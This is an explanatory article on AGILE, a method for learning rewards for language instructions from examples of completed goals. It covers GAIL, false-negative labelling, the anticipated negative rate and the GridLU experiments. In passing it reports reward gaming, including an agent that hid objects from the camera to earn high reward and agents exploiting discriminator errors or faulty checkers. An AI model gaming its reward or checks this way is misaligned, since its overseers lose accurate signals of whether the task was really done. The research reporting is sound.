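# AGILE: learning rewards for language instructions from examples of completed goals

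## Learning a reward from examples of finished tasks

AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) is a machine learning method for training an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to carry out instructions. One neural network learns from examples of finished tasks to recognise when an instruction has been carried out, so nobody has to write a rule for this. Its output is the reward used to train a second network to act. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Felix Hill and colleagues, at the Montreal institute Mila and the AI laboratory DeepMind, described the method in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) and tested it in GridLU, a simulated world of coloured blocks on a five-by-five grid.

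The paper opens with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks" and four pictures of it correctly carried out. The L's position or orientation differs between the pictures, as does the arrangement of irrelevant blue blocks around it. A goal state is a state of the world in which an instruction has been carried out, and most instructions have a great many of them. An L made of four blocks fits into a five-by-five grid in 48 ways if only rotations are allowed, and in 96 if its mirror image also counts as an L. The possible placements of the blue blocks multiply that number further.

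Reinforcement learning is a common way to train an agent for such tasks. The agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, the state changes, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps states to actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and in the standard formulation (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of those numbers. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent learns only to maximise reward, so anything people want but leave out of the reward function has no influence on what it learns to do.

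For one fixed task, the reward function can be a single line of code, such as one that returns 1 at the exit of a maze and 0 elsewhere. A reward function for instructions has to return the right number for every combination of instruction and state, and Bahdanau and colleagues argue that writing one amounts to writing a full interpreter for the instruction language. To check the L of red blocks, the program would have to parse the sentence, pick out the red blocks and compare their positions with every placement that counts as an L. The programmer would have to decide whether the mirror image counts. The program would also need the exact position of each block, which is available from a simulator but not from a camera.

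The authors met this difficulty themselves. To compare against a hand-written reward in one set of experiments, they had to define "above", including whether a block in the top row is above one in the bottom row when the two are in different columns. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only the cell immediately above counts. They still managed to write the program, which covered 990 instructions, so the work is manageable for a small formal language. The argument is stronger for ordinary language, which is so ambiguous and vague that writing a complete reward function would require solving language understanding in general. As evidence of how laborious hand-written interpretation is, the paper cites Terry Winograd, whose SHRDLU program of the early 1970s took English commands about a world of blocks and gave GridLU its name.

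Other researchers had avoided programming rewards by showing the agent every action in a demonstration, which assumes that the demonstrator and the agent have the same controls. AGILE needs only pictures of the result.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL

Learning a reward function from data was an established idea by 2018. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding a reward function for which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions fit equally well, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives, but a recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. It also often takes a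 lot of computation, because many of the algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at each step of the search for a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which avoids this inner loop. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. Training alternates between the two in small steps, so neither has to be fully trained before the other is updated. On most of the harder physics simulations in the paper, the resulting policies reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

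GAIL, however, does not take an instruction as input, so it learns only the skill the expert demonstrated. AGILE adapts the same alternating scheme to many tasks, each specified by a language instruction.

### How AGILE trains its two networks

The reward model, which the paper also calls the discriminator, is a network $D_\phi(c, s)$. It takes an instruction $c$ and an image of a state $s$, and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that $s$ is a goal state for $c$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the same two inputs and gives a probability for each available action. The subscripts $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the two networks, the numbers that training adjusts.

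To learn the difference between goal states and other states, the reward model needs examples of both. The positive examples come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, assembled before training starts, of instructions paired with goal states. Each pair records a finished task and nothing about how anyone finished it. The negative examples come from the agent. As it acts, each state it visits goes into a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ together with the instruction it was following at the time. The buffer holds 100,000 pairs and drops old ones as new ones arrive, so its contents follow the policy's current habits. The reward model's weights change so as to reduce this loss:

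$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1 - D_\phi(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c_i,g_i)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D_\phi(c_i,g_i)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs drawn from the source written beneath it, and $g_i$ is the goal state stored in the dataset with instruction $c_i$. The left-hand term is close to zero when the reward model gives the agent's states a low probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. The right-hand term does the reverse for the stored goal states, growing without limit as their probability approaches 0. The sum of the two terms is the usual cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no classification.

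The method is adversarial because its negatives come from the agent rather than from a fixed collection of wrong states. If the reward model scores a certain kind of state too highly, the policy earns reward there and learns to return. The buffer then fills with such states, and training the reward model on them as negatives lowers their scores. A fixed collection might never have contained these states.

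The reward for the policy at time step $t$ is a cut-off version of the reward model's output:

$$\hat{r}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_\phi(c, s_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore receives 1 whenever the reward model rates the current state as more likely than not to be a goal state, and it gains nothing by raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.99. The policy's weights change so as to increase

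$$R_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\pi_\theta}}\big[\hat{r}_1 + \gamma\,\hat{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\hat{r}_3 + \dots\big] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a supply of training tasks, each an instruction with a starting state, and $\mathcal{G}^{\pi_\theta}$ is the sequences of states produced by running the policy on them. The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards worth slightly less than earlier ones. $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.01, adds a small bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps trying new actions.

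In the published pseudocode, an episode does not end when the agent reaches a rewarded state, and the agent keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays in one. This favours finishing the task sooner, even without an explicit rule about speed. In a 30-step episode, an agent that is in rewarded states from step 12 onwards receives about 15.6 in discounted reward, while one that does so from step 20 receives about 8.6 (before the paper's rescaling of rewards by a factor of ten).

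This is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, except for the hat on $\hat{r}_t$, which means that the reward is learned. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could therefore optimize it. The authors used A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel and update shared weights.

One instruction in the experiments is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The example below uses this instruction and the paper's settings to show how the parts of AGILE work together, but its events and probabilities are invented.

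1. The agent receives the instruction and a grid with a red circle, a blue square and one distracting block. It has 30 actions. It wanders onto the circle, picks it up and, at step 12, drops it in the cell to the left of the square.
2. The reward model is still poor. In its positive examples a red circle always touches a blue square, and it has picked up the contact but not the direction. It outputs 0.6 for the new state. That exceeds 0.5, so the agent receives a reward of 1, and goes on receiving it while the blocks stay where they are.
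3. A3C updates the policy, and the actions that led to this wrong arrangement become more likely. The arrangement, paired with the instruction, goes into the buffer.
4. The reward model trains on a batch of 256 pairs, half of them stored goal states and half of them states the agent visited. The wrong arrangement adds $-\log(1-0.6)$, or about 0.92, to the loss. A stored goal state that the model already rates at 0.9 adds about 0.11. The update mostly lowers the score of the wrong arrangement.
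5. After enough such updates the score drops below 0.5 and the reward for that arrangement stops. The agent has to find some other state that pays, and a circle dropped above the square now does.

In the real system these steps overlap, with fifteen parallel workers training the policy while another trains the reward model. The authors found it crucial to limit the size of the reward model's weights after each update. The loss as written also counts the agent's successes as negative examples, because a state where the circle is above the square goes into the buffer like any other. This problem grows as the agent improves, so the authors discard the agent states that the reward model scores highest before they compute the loss.

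### Where AGILE departs from GAIL

The most obvious difference from GAIL is that both of AGILE's networks take the instruction $c$ as an input. One trained AGILE agent can therefore have as many skills as the language has instructions, whereas a GAIL agent has one.

AGILE's reward model also receives states without the actions taken in them, while GAIL's discriminator receives both. GAIL therefore rewards the agent for acting as the expert did, whereas AGILE rewards it for reaching the right result by any route. Because AGILE's reward model doesn't need actions, a labelled picture can serve as an example. However, a single picture can't show whether the agent followed an instruction about manner, such as carrying a block without passing the centre of the grid. Bahdanau and colleagues considered only commands that specify a set of end results and left full trajectories to later work.

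The remaining difference is that AGILE applies a cut-off at 0.5 to the discriminator's output, whereas GAIL takes a logarithm. An early version of the paper argued that the cut-off reward was preferable to a "GAIL-style reward", which it took to be $\log D_\phi(c, s_t)$. Appendix B of the final version acknowledges that this was the wrong translation of GAIL into AGILE's notation. GAIL does use $\log D(s,a)$, but as a cost for the policy to minimise, and Ho and Ermon train their discriminator to output high values for the agent's behaviour, whereas AGILE's outputs high values for the stored examples. Reversing the discriminator's output turns $D$ into $1-D$, and changing a cost into a reward flips the sign, so the correct GAIL-style reward is $-\log(1 - D_\phi(c, s_t))$.

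The two formulas behave quite differently:

| Reward model's output $D$ | AGILE's reward | $\log D$ (early version) | $-\log(1-D)$ (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.11 | 2.30 |

The early formula penalises every state and uses most of its range to distinguish bad states from terrible ones. The corrected formula gives almost no reward for hopeless states and increasingly large rewards for convincing ones, so it closely resembles AGILE's own reward with the step smoothed out. The sign of the reward also matters. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a study of imitation methods in the GAIL family, points out that a reward which can never be negative acts as a bonus for staying alive and gives poor results where the agent should finish quickly, while $\log D$, which is never positive, cannot express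 such a bonus. GridLU episodes run for a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for that distortion. The AGILE team never ran their method with the corrected formula, though they expect it would work. The cut-off worked well for them, but there is no evidence that it beats GAIL's actual reward.

### Two ways of reading an instruction

The GridLU instructions are written in a small formal language rather than English. The one about the circle and the square is `NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))`. Most of the experiments use a neural module network, which the program assembles for each instruction by following the instruction's grammar. There are twelve modules: three for colours, three for shapes, five for spatial relations and one for the agent itself. The image goes into the modules for "circle" and "square", their outputs go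 to "red" and "blue", and the outputs of those go to "north from". All the modules share image-processing weights, but each has its own learned set of numbers that scale and shift the result, a technique called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation).

This design relies partly on the kind of hand-coding that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The network has to learn what "north from" means, but a hand-written grammar already specifies which object is north of which. The authors therefore also tried a design without that help. An LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one element at a time, reads the instruction as a plain string of tokens, and its final state supplies the scaling and shifting numbers for an ordinary five-layer image network. This design did nearly as well on the spatial-relations task. It is better evidence than the first design for the authors' suggestion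 that AGILE could work with natural language, although its instructions still came from the same tidy grammar.

With either design, the policy and the reward model have nearly the same architecture but share no weights. The authors can therefore reuse a trained reward model to train a policy in changed conditions. They expect knowledge of what an instruction means to transfer to new settings better than knowledge of how to carry it out.

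### Versions of the paper

The first version of the paper, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, took its title from that distinction. Bahdanau, Hill, Jan Leike, Edward Hughes, Pushmeet Kohli and Edward Grefenstette presented it on 1 May at a workshop of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Bahdanau did the work as an intern at DeepMind. A longer preprint, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, came out in June 2018. The version for the main ICLR conference in New Orleans in May 2019 introduced the present title and added a seventh author, Seyed Arian Hosseini.

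Justin Fu and three co-authors worked on the same problem at the same time. Their paper, *From Language to Goals*, applies inverse reinforcement learning to instructions that an agent follows by sight. Bahdanau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this paper and their own are the first to learn rewards for instructions directly from pixels.

More recent systems start from large pretrained models that connect images with language. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 such models as sources of reward for robots. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to provide rewards was more accurate overall than much larger general models, but the paper still describes reward modelling as a key bottleneck for real-world reinforcement learning. *RoboJev* (2026) adapts a pretrained model to detect whether a robot has succeeded at its task, using recordings labelled as successes or failures.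 AGILE had no labelled failures, so it used the agent's own states instead.

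## When the agent's successes are labelled as failures

AGILE labels every state the agent visits as a negative example, including goal states. Research papers call these mislabelled goal states false negatives. One success produces many of them, because the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. An agent that reaches the goal at step 12 of 30 and then leaves the blocks alone adds 19 false negatives to the buffer and only 11 correctly labelled states.

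### What the labels teach an ideal reward model

A short calculation gives the output that these labels would produce in a reward model with unlimited capacity and training. Take a single pair of instruction $c$ and state $s$. Let $e$ be its frequency among the stored examples and $a$ its frequency among the agent's states. Its contribution to the loss is

$$\ell(D) = -a\log(1-D) - e\log D$$

The derivative, $a/(1-D) - e/D$, is zero when $D = e/(e+a)$. The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The ideal reward model is therefore

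$$D^*(c,s) = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}(c,s)}{p_{\text{examples}}(c,s) + p_{\text{agent}}(c,s)}$$

This formula only compares two frequencies and has no term for whether $s$ is a goal state. While the agent always fails, the comparison still gives the right answer, because a goal state appears only in the examples and gets 1, and a wrong state appears only in the buffer and gets 0. Once the agent succeeds, goal states also enter the buffer, and the comparison can give the wrong answer. AGILE gives a reward when $D$ exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when $p_{\text{examples}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{agent}}$, so a goal state is rewarded only while it is more common in the examples than in the agent's own experience.

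Suppose, using invented numbers, that an instruction has four goal states, each making up a quarter of the examples. The agent has learned to reach one of them and spends 60% of its time there and the rest in wrong states. For that goal state, $D = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.60)$, or about 0.29, so a correct result earns no reward. The other three still have $D = 1$, so the agent can gain reward by switching to another correct arrangement, until it has visited that one too often as well. A perfect agent that divided its time among the four exactly as the examples do would have $D = 0.5$ everywhere, which is not above the cut-off, and would earn no reward at all. GAIL aims for this balance because its policy is supposed to become indistinguishable from the expert, whereas an AGILE agent only has to complete the task.

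Mislabelling doesn't always remove the reward, though. If the agent spread the same 60% evenly over the four goal states, each would have $D = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15)$, or about 0.63, and the agent would still be rewarded for reaching it. Mislabelling does harm when the agent keeps ending in the same goal state, which reinforcement learning encourages. Once a policy reliably reaches one goal state, little besides the small bonus for randomness favours reaching others.

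In GridLU the exact same image rarely appears twice, so a real reward model compares the frequencies of features rather than of whole states. If the agent usually ends an episode standing on the block it has just dropped, but could be anywhere in the stored examples, then standing on the block becomes evidence of failure, even though the agent's position is irrelevant to the instruction.

### Discarding the most convincing states

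Bahdanau and colleagues discard the states that the reward model scores highest, because these are the most likely to be successes, and use the rest as negative examples. The share they keep is the anticipated negative rate, $\rho$. Setting $\rho$ to 100% means discarding nothing, and their preliminary experiments clearly showed that this stops the reward model from learning properly. Setting it too low removes the most informative negatives, the wrong states that look almost right. They recommend tuning $\rho$ separately for each task.

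The table below applies this rule to 1,000 agent states, of which 600 are goal states. It assumes a perfect ranking and uses the four equally common goal states from the earlier illustration.

| | Nothing discarded | Top 25% discarded | Top 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| States kept as negatives | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Mislabelled successes among them | 600 | 350 | 0 |
| Wrong states discarded | 0 | 0 | 150 |
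| $D$ if all 600 successes are the same goal state | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| $D$ for each goal state if the 600 are spread evenly | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1 |

The agent that repeats itself still gets no reward for its correct result when a quarter of the states are discarded, so this barely helps. Discarding three quarters solves the problem completely but also removes 150 correctly labelled negatives.

A reward model's own ratings can be used to repair it because the ranking needs only their order to be right, whereas the reward depends on whether they exceed 0.5. In the illustration, the favourite goal state's rating has dropped to 0.29, so reaching it no longer earns a reward. It still ranks above every wrong state, so the rule can find it.

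A fixed $\rho$ also can't suit all of training. If only 20 of the first 1,000 states are goal states, discarding 750 loses at least 730 correct negatives, including all the near misses. Bahdanau and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off on the spatial-relations task. Training started faster with larger values of $\rho$, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Setting $\rho = 25\%$ kept performance stable and gave their best results.

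### Does 25% mean kept or discarded?

It is unclear which column of the table describes those best results. In both the June 2018 preprint and the final paper, the authors write that they "discard the top $1-\rho$ percent as potential false negatives", so $\rho = 25\%$ would mean discarding 75% of the agent's states. But Rohin Shah, who summarised the preprint in June 2018 in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of AI safety research, wrote that they drop the top 25%.

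The pseudocode in the final paper agrees with Shah. It draws $BS/(2(1-\rho))$ agent states for a batch of size $BS$, which is about 171 states when $BS = 256$ and $\rho = 0.25$. Discarding a quarter of them leaves 128, the half of the batch that should be negative, whereas keeping only a quarter leaves 43. The formula also divides by zero at $\rho = 100\%$, which the paper defines as no discarding.

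Some of the paper's results suggest that $\rho$ is the share of examples kept, and others that it is the share discarded. With larger values of $\rho$, the reward model became accurate sooner and then got worse. This is expected if $\rho$ is the share kept, since a larger share includes more near misses at the start and more mislabelled successes at the end. But with larger values the reward model also gave more and more false rewards, that is, rewards for states that are not goal states. This fits better if $\rho$ is the share discarded, because a reward model that never trains on near misses will keep rewarding them. Mislabelled successes should mainly cause the opposite error, withheld rewards, which stayed below 3% throughout.

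Neither version of the paper resolves the conflict, and there appears to be no released code to check. The written definition is more likely to be correct than the formula, because it appears in both words and symbols, and the name "anticipated negative rate" fits the share of states kept as negatives much better than the share thrown away. A mistake in one formula would explain the mismatch, though the formula may be closer to the code that produced the results.

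### Shah's objection about near misses

Shah was somewhat surprised that the rule worked. He would have expected the reward model to overrate some states that are close to a goal. The rule would discard these states because they rank near the top, so they would never serve as negative examples and the mistake would never be corrected. He did not know whether to expect the problem in other environments, or whether there was a good reason for it not to arise.

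How serious the problem is depends on how much the rule discards. Suppose that the reward model wrongly gives 0.6 to a circle placed to the left of the square, and that the agent makes an equivalent mistake in every episode, reaching the wrong arrangement at step 12 and staying there. These arrangements then make up 63% of the buffer. If the rule discards the top 25% of the buffer, the other 38 percentage points remain and form about half of the negative examples, so the rating falls and the reward stops. If the rule discards the top 75%, it removes all of the wrong arrangements, and the agent can collect false rewards indefinitely. The agent would have to reach the wrong arrangement by step 8 for any of these states to count as negatives. The objection is therefore much stronger against the rule in the AGILE paper than against the one Shah described.

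Smaller errors could go uncorrected either way. The ranking covers all 990 instructions together, so if an agent misunderstood one of the five spatial relations, its wrong arrangements might make up only about 13% of the buffer. If they ranked highest, discarding the top 25% would remove them all.

Once genuine successes become common, they help keep near misses in training. The reward model trains on real goal states as positives, so it should usually rate genuine successes above near misses. The table's example has 600 genuine successes. If 250 states are discarded, the successes can fill all of those places, and every near miss ranked below them stays in training. If 750 are discarded, the 150 highest-rated wrong states are discarded too.

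In practice, most of the errors did go away. The reward model's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on $\rho$, but with $\rho = 25\%$ its accuracy later peaked at 99.5%. Generalisation is a plausible reason. The reward model may never train on the circle immediately to the left of the square as a negative, but it does train on circles two cells to the left or diagonally below, and can learn the direction from those. This is easy in GridLU because the same five relations recur in every instruction. A task with more varied ways of nearly succeeding would be a harder test of the objection, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not isolate the effect in GridLU.

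### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, rather than assuming they are all failures. They adapt an existing technique for training a classifier from positive and unlabelled data.

Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. Let $R^0$ be the average loss on a set of states when the correct answer for all of them is "failure", and $R^1$ the same when the correct answer is "success". The loss from calling every agent state a failure has two parts, one from the real failures and one from the successes. The stored examples are successes too, so they can provide an estimate of the unwanted part, which is then subtracted:

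$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(\text{agent}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{examples})$$

The full training loss is

$$\eta\,R^1(\text{examples}) + \max\big(-\beta,\; R^0(\text{agent}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{examples})\big)$$

The maximum is there because a real loss on failures can't be negative, while the estimate can. A large network could otherwise keep lowering the total by rating its memorised examples ever closer to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how far below zero the estimate may go, and Xu and Denil set it to 0 in their imitation experiments. (When they restate this loss with logarithms in the paper's next equation, they appear to have swapped the agent's data and the examples inside the maximum.)

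In the example of 600 successes in 1,000 states, $\eta$ is 0.6. If the successes are spread evenly over the four goal states, each makes up 0.15 of the agent's data. The subtraction removes $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ for each, which cancels the wrong labels exactly. If all 600 successes are the same goal state, that state makes up 0.60 of the data, but the subtraction still removes only 0.15 for it, leaving 0.45 wrongly labelled. The method assumes that the agent succeeds in the same variety of ways as the expert, so it corrects too little for goal states that the agent repeats more often.

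The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm, which had to lift a toy banana or stack a red cube on a blue one. The reward models took camera images as input and learned from 50 expert demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method came close to the expert on walking. On lifting, ordinary GAIL failed from the start. GAIL did better when its training images were heavily altered, a standard protection against memorising, but agents trained with the new loss learned faster and ended close to the expert. On stacking, these agents fell short of the best possible performance but did much better than GAIL with altered images.

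Xu and Denil also examined GAIL's failure on the lifting task. As the agent improved, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. It was recognising particular recordings rather than the task. With the new loss, it accepted every demonstration in both sets throughout training.

The new loss still requires choosing $\eta$ by hand, much as AGILE requires choosing $\rho$. On lifting, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, a high value made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best. The best values for walking and stacking were 0.25 and 0.7. Xu and Denil point out that $\eta$ ought to rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed.

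Their paper also illustrates the danger of using no agent states as negatives. In a separate experiment, they trained reward models on a fixed set of states with known rewards, and one model gave high rewards to a stacking agent that had hidden all the objects from the camera.

### Swapping the instructions

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), which Bahdanau also co-authored, measures how much harm the mislabelled successes do. Its tasks come from BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and receives instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The discriminator judges whole episodes, including the actions, because a single view doesn't always show whether the agent did as instructed.

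To isolate the effect of the wrong labels, the authors used the environment's ground-truth reward to identify the agent's successful episodes and removed those episodes from the negative examples. They call this diagnostic oracle filtering. The agent never receives the ground-truth reward, so the only change is the removal of the wrong labels. Oracle filtering isn't a practical remedy, since it needs the reward function that the method is meant to replace.

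Their practical remedy is to attach a random different instruction to each of the agent's episodes before using it as a negative example. An episode in which the agent went to the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" but almost certainly a failure for "go to the red ball". Nearly all the negatives are then correct, even if the agent is perfect, and the share of successes doesn't need to be estimated.

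If swapping gives an episode an instruction that mentions an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can reject the episode without looking at what the agent did. To address this weakness, a second discriminator learns to tell finished demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' outputs.

The table gives success rates when the methods had one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations an agent needs to solve each task by copying the expert's actions.

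| Task | Demonstrations (approx.) | GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering | Swapped instructions and second discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1,950 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Removing the wrong labels nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on the first task and more than doubled it on the third, which is strong evidence that those labels were hurting performance. The effect shrinks with more data. With the full set of demonstrations, GAIL reached 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9% on the three tasks without any correction. Something besides mislabelled successes also limited GAIL, since on the third task it reached only 97.4% with oracle filtering and the full set, while swapping reached 99.3%.

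The paper also tests swapping instructions on the expert's demonstrations alone, so that the discriminator never trains on the agent's behaviour. With the full set of demonstrations, this agent succeeded at the third task only 53.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that it may have been exploiting the discriminator's errors. Adding the second discriminator raised the success rate to 99.6%.

When an episode ends was also important. The BabyAI agent can end an episode with a "done" action, while AGILE's agent has to wait in a goal state. Without this action, success on the third task fell from 99.6% to 15.9% in a test with one eighth of the demonstrations. The authors attribute the benefit to fitting more episodes into the same amount of experience.

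Swapping would produce some wrong labels in GridLU, because some differently worded instructions mean the same thing. For example, a circle is east of a square whenever the square is west of the circle. A state with a red circle above a blue square also satisfies the vaguer instruction to put a circle above a square. A random swap among 990 instructions would seldom produce such a pair, and a programmer could exclude the exact equivalents in advance. Żołna and colleagues describe AGILE's discarding rule as another heuristic solution to the same problem, but they did not include it in their comparisons.

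## What the agent learned in the grid world

GridLU is a five-by-five grid surrounded by walls. Its blocks come in three shapes and three colours. The agent is a cursor that can move up, down, left or right, and a fifth action picks up the block in its cell or puts down the block it is carrying. The agent can pass over blocks unless it is carrying one, in which case it can enter only empty cells. Both networks receive the whole grid as a small colour image, in which the cursor changes colour while it carries a block.

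Bahdanau and colleagues set two tasks in this world. GridLU-Relations is about positions, such as one block directly above another. A hand-written program computes its ground-truth reward, so they could compare AGILE with ordinary reinforcement learning. GridLU-Arrangements is about shapes built from four blocks. They deliberately wrote no reward function for it and judged the results by eye.

### Spatial relations

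Each GridLU-Relations instruction names two things and the relation that should hold between them: one is north, south, east or west of the other, or both are in the same place. An instruction can describe a block by its colour, its shape or both, which makes 15 descriptions. Of the 990 instructions, 840 concern two blocks and 150 concern the agent's own position, such as standing directly below a triangle. The grid contains the blocks the instruction requires and one random extra block. An episode lasts 30 steps and counts as a success if its last state is a goal state.

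Every agent trained for 500 million steps, and each result is an average of five runs. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes at its best setting of $\rho$. Plain A3C, trained on the ground-truth reward, learned more slowly and did worse than AGILE. A3C-RP, which also had the ground-truth reward, reached 99.9%. It also replays the states just before a reward and predicts whether the reward will come, which strengthens the association between an instruction and the states that satisfy it. With the LSTM design, which reads the instruction as a plain string, AGILE reached 97.5% and trained almost as fast as A3C-RP with the same design.

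AGILE needed many examples to achieve these results. It succeeded more than half the time with 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, but its best performance required about 130,000. The success rates are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest reached at any point in training, and someone without a ground-truth reward would not know when the agent had reached it.

### Did the early mistakes help?

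Oddly, AGILE's learned, imperfect reward trained an agent better than a perfect one did. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the imperfections helped by creating a sort of curriculum, meaning a sequence of training tasks that goes from easy to hard. Under the ground-truth reward, an untrained agent gets no reward until it happens to pick up a suitable block, carry it and drop it in exactly the right cell. AGILE's reward model, by contrast, has a false-positive rate of 20% to 50% during the first 4% of the training run. Some of those false rewards probably went to partial successes, such as a circle on the wrong side of the square, and an agent rewarded for these learns to pick up and carry blocks. As the reward model improves, the easy rewards disappear and the agent has to get the details right.

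The false rewards and the faster learning occurred in the same runs, but no experiment in the paper tests whether one caused the other. A direct test would train a new policy from scratch using the finished reward model, with the reward model's weights frozen. That model is about 99.5% accurate from the first step, so the new policy would get few early false rewards. If early false rewards do speed up learning, the new policy should learn about as slowly as plain A3C.

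False rewards have done harm in other experiments. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a reward function that correctly rewarded each step of a task, then with two flawed versions. One left out some of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but added a small one-off reward at places scattered over the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. However, the added rewards were unrelated to progress on the task, and the reward function never stopped giving them. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour may sometimes help an agent explore.

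*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models trained against a faulty automatic checker. The effect of a false reward depended mainly on how often the model already showed the wrongly rewarded behaviour and on how well that behaviour agreed with the true reward. A circle on the wrong side of the square is quite close to the instructed arrangement, so rewarding it by mistake is comparatively useful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. An AGILE policy can do both, but each repetition also gives the reward model another negative example, at least if the discarding rule does not remove it. The curriculum hypothesis is therefore plausible for AGILE, where the reward model keeps learning, but much less plausible for a fixed reward model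 with the same error rate.

### Instructions the agent had not trained on

Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a random 10% of the 990 instructions from training to test whether AGILE could handle new ones. The agent did as well on the withheld instructions as on the rest, so it had not simply memorised the ones it was trained on.

This was an easy test, though, because every colour, shape and relation still appeared in many training instructions. Each instruction also has an equivalent that names the two things in the opposite order, so if a random tenth of the instructions is held out, about 90% of those still have their equivalent in the training set. The result also doesn't support the authors' expectation that knowledge of "what" transfers better than knowledge of "how", because the policy handled the new instructions without further training.

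### Red squares that cannot move

Another test changed the physics but not the instructions. After training AGILE as usual, the authors made all red squares immovable. An agent that used to put a red square below a circle by moving the square now had to move the circle. The instruction still meant the same thing, so the reward model should have stayed accurate. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The authors then trained the policy further, using the frozen reward model as its only source of reward, and success rose to 69.3%.

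AGILE presents this as evidence that the reward model's knowledge transfers, but Shah was surprised that the recovery was so small. He argued that if the reward model was still about 99.5% accurate, the policy should have returned to about 98%. Some tasks become impossible when red squares can't move, but Shah accepted that this effect was small. The paper describes the instructions as still achievable "in almost all cases".

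The effect may have been larger than either of them thought. Suppose the instruction is to put a circle directly above a red square, and the red square starts in the top row. The agent used to be able to carry the square down first. Now it can't, so there is no cell above the square and the task is impossible. GridLU normally places each block in a random cell, so the red square starts in the top row one time in five. The same is true of the other three directions and their edges. A few of these tasks remain possible because the extra block happens to be another red square. If the test used the normal starting positions, the highest possible success rate was therefore a little over 80%, and fine-tuning recovered more than half of the loss that could be recovered.

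That still leaves a gap of more than ten percentage points. Shah hypothesized that the trained policy was overconfident. A policy that has learned to fetch the red square gives very little probability to anything else, so during fine-tuning it keeps trying to pick up a block that won't move and seldom discovers the alternative. He predicted that a policy trained from scratch on the same frozen reward model would do better, but would probably need far more experience.

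AGILE does not include this experiment, but *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a similar one. It learns a reward in a small maze, moves the walls, and then trains a new policy on that reward. The reward transferred well when it depended only on states. When it also depended on the agent's actions, the agent followed the old route, which was now blocked. AGILE's reward model also depends only on states, which makes Shah's prediction more credible.

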